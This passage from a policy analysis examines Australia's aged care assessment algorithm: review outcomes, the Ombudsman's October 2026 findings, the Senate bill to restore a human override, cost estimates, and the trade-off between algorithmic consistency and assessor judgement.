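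Later figures in the consumer publication Aged Care Guide, from when an override bill was before the Senate, are easier to interpret:

| Outcome of the request | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 40% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 19% |

Reviewers changed 59 per cent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. As with American insurance appeals, that can't be the error rate for all decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review. The 215 withdrawals are harder to explain. Some people may have obtained a correction or a new assessment, and others may have given up, gone into a nursing home or died.

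The reviewers' powers matter more than their speed. A reviewer who reconsiders a funding level presumably has to apply the same rules as the delegate. The reviewer could correct a wrong answer in the assessment, and the level would be recalculated. But if the level was too low even with every answer right, the reviewer would have no more authority to raise it than the assessor had. Hiring more reviewers would have shortened the queue without expanding their authority.

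In June 2026 the health minister, Mark Butler, announced a three-month review of the tool by his department. Egan (2026), in *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, reported that the review excluded human oversight, but that assessors could now correct errors in an assessment. This helps people whose assessors made a mistake. But assessors who aren't allowed to change the level may be tempted to change the answers that produce it. Counsellors in Poland's job centres could do the same. If Australian assessors did this, the department would see fewer disagreements with the algorithm and have worse data for improving it.

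The government has also promised a route for difficult cases. According to The Weekly SOURCE (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said in July that delegates would be able to escalate cases to the System Governor, who heads the department. In October, the government confirmed a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to start in January 2027. The Australian Greens objected in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* that the July proposal covered only "outlier" cases.

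The department's capacity to review escalated cases is a further worry. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. If delegates escalated just 1 per cent of these, the department would get around 38 cases a week, slightly more than the number that overwhelmed its reviewers at the start. A narrow definition of "exceptional" would keep the numbers manageable, but it would exclude people like Margaret, because Parkinson's disease is common and people who have it often have good mornings.

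### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April 2026, which the Australian Human Rights Commission supported (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In his 26 October report, he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably.

EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says that the public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's entries led to a result. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and published rules and algorithms, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. On 6 October, less than three weeks before the report, the department had published information about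 the funding algorithm, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

The Ombudsman also rejected part of the department's evidence. The department had cited the 2023 trial and the assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. He replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the political party The Nationals, officials had already confirmed to a Senate committee that the current algorithm had no live trial before it began to determine people's funding.

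According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian report, the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, or made sure that their employers met the quality-control requirements in their contracts. This complicates the case for giving assessors the last word, because the quality of an override depends on the person who uses it.

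The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool assigned the right funding levels or estimate how many people got a wrong one. Some news coverage nevertheless reported that many outcomes were inappropriate. Complaints can identify individual failures, and the Ombudsman's report includes serious ones. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs but faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Even a hundred such complaints would not show whether the algorithm gets 2 per cent or 30 per cent of funding levels wrong.

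One of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations was a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He doubted that the escalation route would be enough. The department only "noted" the proposal and cited that route.

### Parliament and the government's defence

The opposition had tried to restore the override months earlier. In June 2026 Senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill that, according to HelloCare (2026), would have let qualified assessors once again vary results they judged inaccurate. It would also have required decision notices to explain how the tool and the assessor's judgement had contributed, and allowed a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who thought the algorithm had got it wrong.

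The bill passed the Senate on 2 July with only Labor, the governing party, voting against it. It has not become law because it must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking it there.

In late November a Senate committee also asked for an immediate change to the law to let a person intervene at the point of assessment. This was one of 19 recommendations in its interim report, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. Labor's senators reserved their position until the final report, which the committee has postponed to November 2027.

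The department defends the assessment system by arguing that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. Rae has said that Labor doubled the aged care budget to A$44 billion, and he blames providers' limited capacity for unspent money. Butler and Rae have admitted that the system "isn't always getting it right" and have commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to reach Parliament in the first half of 2027.

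In June Rae announced a special priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease. In doing so, he accepted that the general algorithm had served one group badly, and he corrected it with another rule instead of giving assessors discretion. The government would presumably like to fix the tool's other faults the same way. This approach works for a disease with a clear diagnosis that ministers know about, but it does less for someone with three ordinary conditions that make each other worse.

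### Changing one thing at a time

A better interface would have helped with part of the problem. If the form asked about bad days, Margaret's assessor could record them. A clear explanation of the result might also reveal a wrong entry before the delegate signed, and the assessor could then correct it with the editing function. But when the answers are right and the level is wrong, a clearer screen doesn't let the assessor change the level. For that, she needed permission to use the override function the software already had.

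Even improving the form would soon have become a legal question. A software team could add a box for bad days, but the criteria for each level are in the rules, so the answer might not affect Margaret's funding until somebody amended the rules. The department may have had more freedom to change the regression equations, which are not in the rules.

Changing the law alone would have made the largest immediate difference to funding levels. The assessor has already visited the person, so she has information that the algorithm lacks. The government also already pays for her time. In December 2024 it awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for assessments, or about A$1,500 per assessment at 200,000 a year, although the contracts may cover other work. Letting the assessor act on what she saw would add little to that cost, whereas a later review has to be started by someone who has never met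 the person.

The law wouldn't provide everything else that meaningful review requires. Some assessors may lack the required qualifications, and assessors work under pressure. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to ANAO. If the department continued to treat overrides as a matter for contract management, assessors might confirm nearly every result, as Poland's clerks did. The bill's right to a new assessment would also lengthen the queue. At the 2024–25 rate, assessors would have seen about 130,000 people in the programme's first eight months. If one in ten asked to be assessed again, the 13,000 extra visits would cost roughly A$20 million.

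More money for staff alone would have left Margaret at level 3. Extra assessors would have reached her sooner but entered the same answers, and extra reviewers would have applied the same rules. This is the strongest evidence that the law was the binding constraint on funding levels.

Letting assessors override the algorithm would not reduce waiting times overall. By 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people were receiving ongoing packages, while over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help the government had approved for them. An assessor with the power to change priorities could move the woman with the neurological disease up the queue, but everybody she overtook would wait longer. Only more packages, and enough workers to deliver them, would shorten the wait for everyone. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws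 in the IAT, long waits, higher prices and co-payments as settings that too often speed up older people's decline, and an override would address only the flaws in the IAT.

The law is plausibly strict because overrides cost money, which would support the view that policy and money are the main limit. Adjacent funding levels differ by about A$9,600 a year on average. If assessors eventually moved a tenth of the 390,000 recipients up one level, the government would have to make about A$375 million more available each year. That is under 1 per cent of the aged care budget, but ministers couldn't be sure that assessors would stop at a tenth.

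This worry may or may not explain the rule. In its talking points, the department defends the rule on grounds of consistency and doesn't mention savings, but officials blacked out much of the surrounding correspondence. Crossbench MP Rebekha Sharkie told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. An underspend makes a shortage of money a less convincing explanation, although it doesn't prove that the government could afford higher levels permanently. Robodebt's savings depended on wrong debts, but here a government could allow overrides and still control its spending by setting a budget for them.

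### What a consistent algorithm offers

The department's best argument is that assessors differ. Suppose three of them visited the same man and recommended levels 3, 4 and 5. Based on the average gap between levels, he would get about A$19,000 a year more under the highest recommendation than under the lowest. An algorithm gives the same level for the same answers, whichever assessor entered them and however well the man's daughter argues his case. If assessors could override it freely, families with confidence and good English might gain more than those without, and the extra spending could leave less for people still in the queue.

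Central rules also let the government correct a mistake for everyone it affected, whereas an assessor who overrides Margaret's level helps only Margaret.

However, the algorithm is consistent only after the assessor has entered the answers. One assessor may record that Margaret walks safely, while another, who asks about Tuesday, records that she often can't. The algorithm will apply the same rules to both forms and assign her a different level for each.

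Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* accepts that experts disagree even when they use good tools, but argues that errors in the IAT's 11 tests compound when the algorithm combines them. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. But most people don't take every test, and one slightly wrong score needn't change the funding level. The article's more serious objection is that no studies show how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need, so nobody knows whether the algorithm's consistent answers are usually good ones.

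The department could have begun to find out at launch by asking assessors who disagreed with the algorithm to record the level they would have chosen, even if that level had no effect. The override prompt already asked for a reason. Instead, the department monitored overrides to discourage improper ones. A few months of recorded disagreements would have shown whether assessors mostly wanted higher levels, whether they agreed with each other, and which conditions came up most often.

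The independent review due in 2027 could still do this properly by having two clinicians separately assess each of a few hundred people without seeing the algorithm's result. If the clinicians usually agreed with each other and disagreed with the algorithm, the case for an override would be very strong. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the algorithm, the government would have much better evidence for its rule than the 22,000 assessments it has relied on so far.
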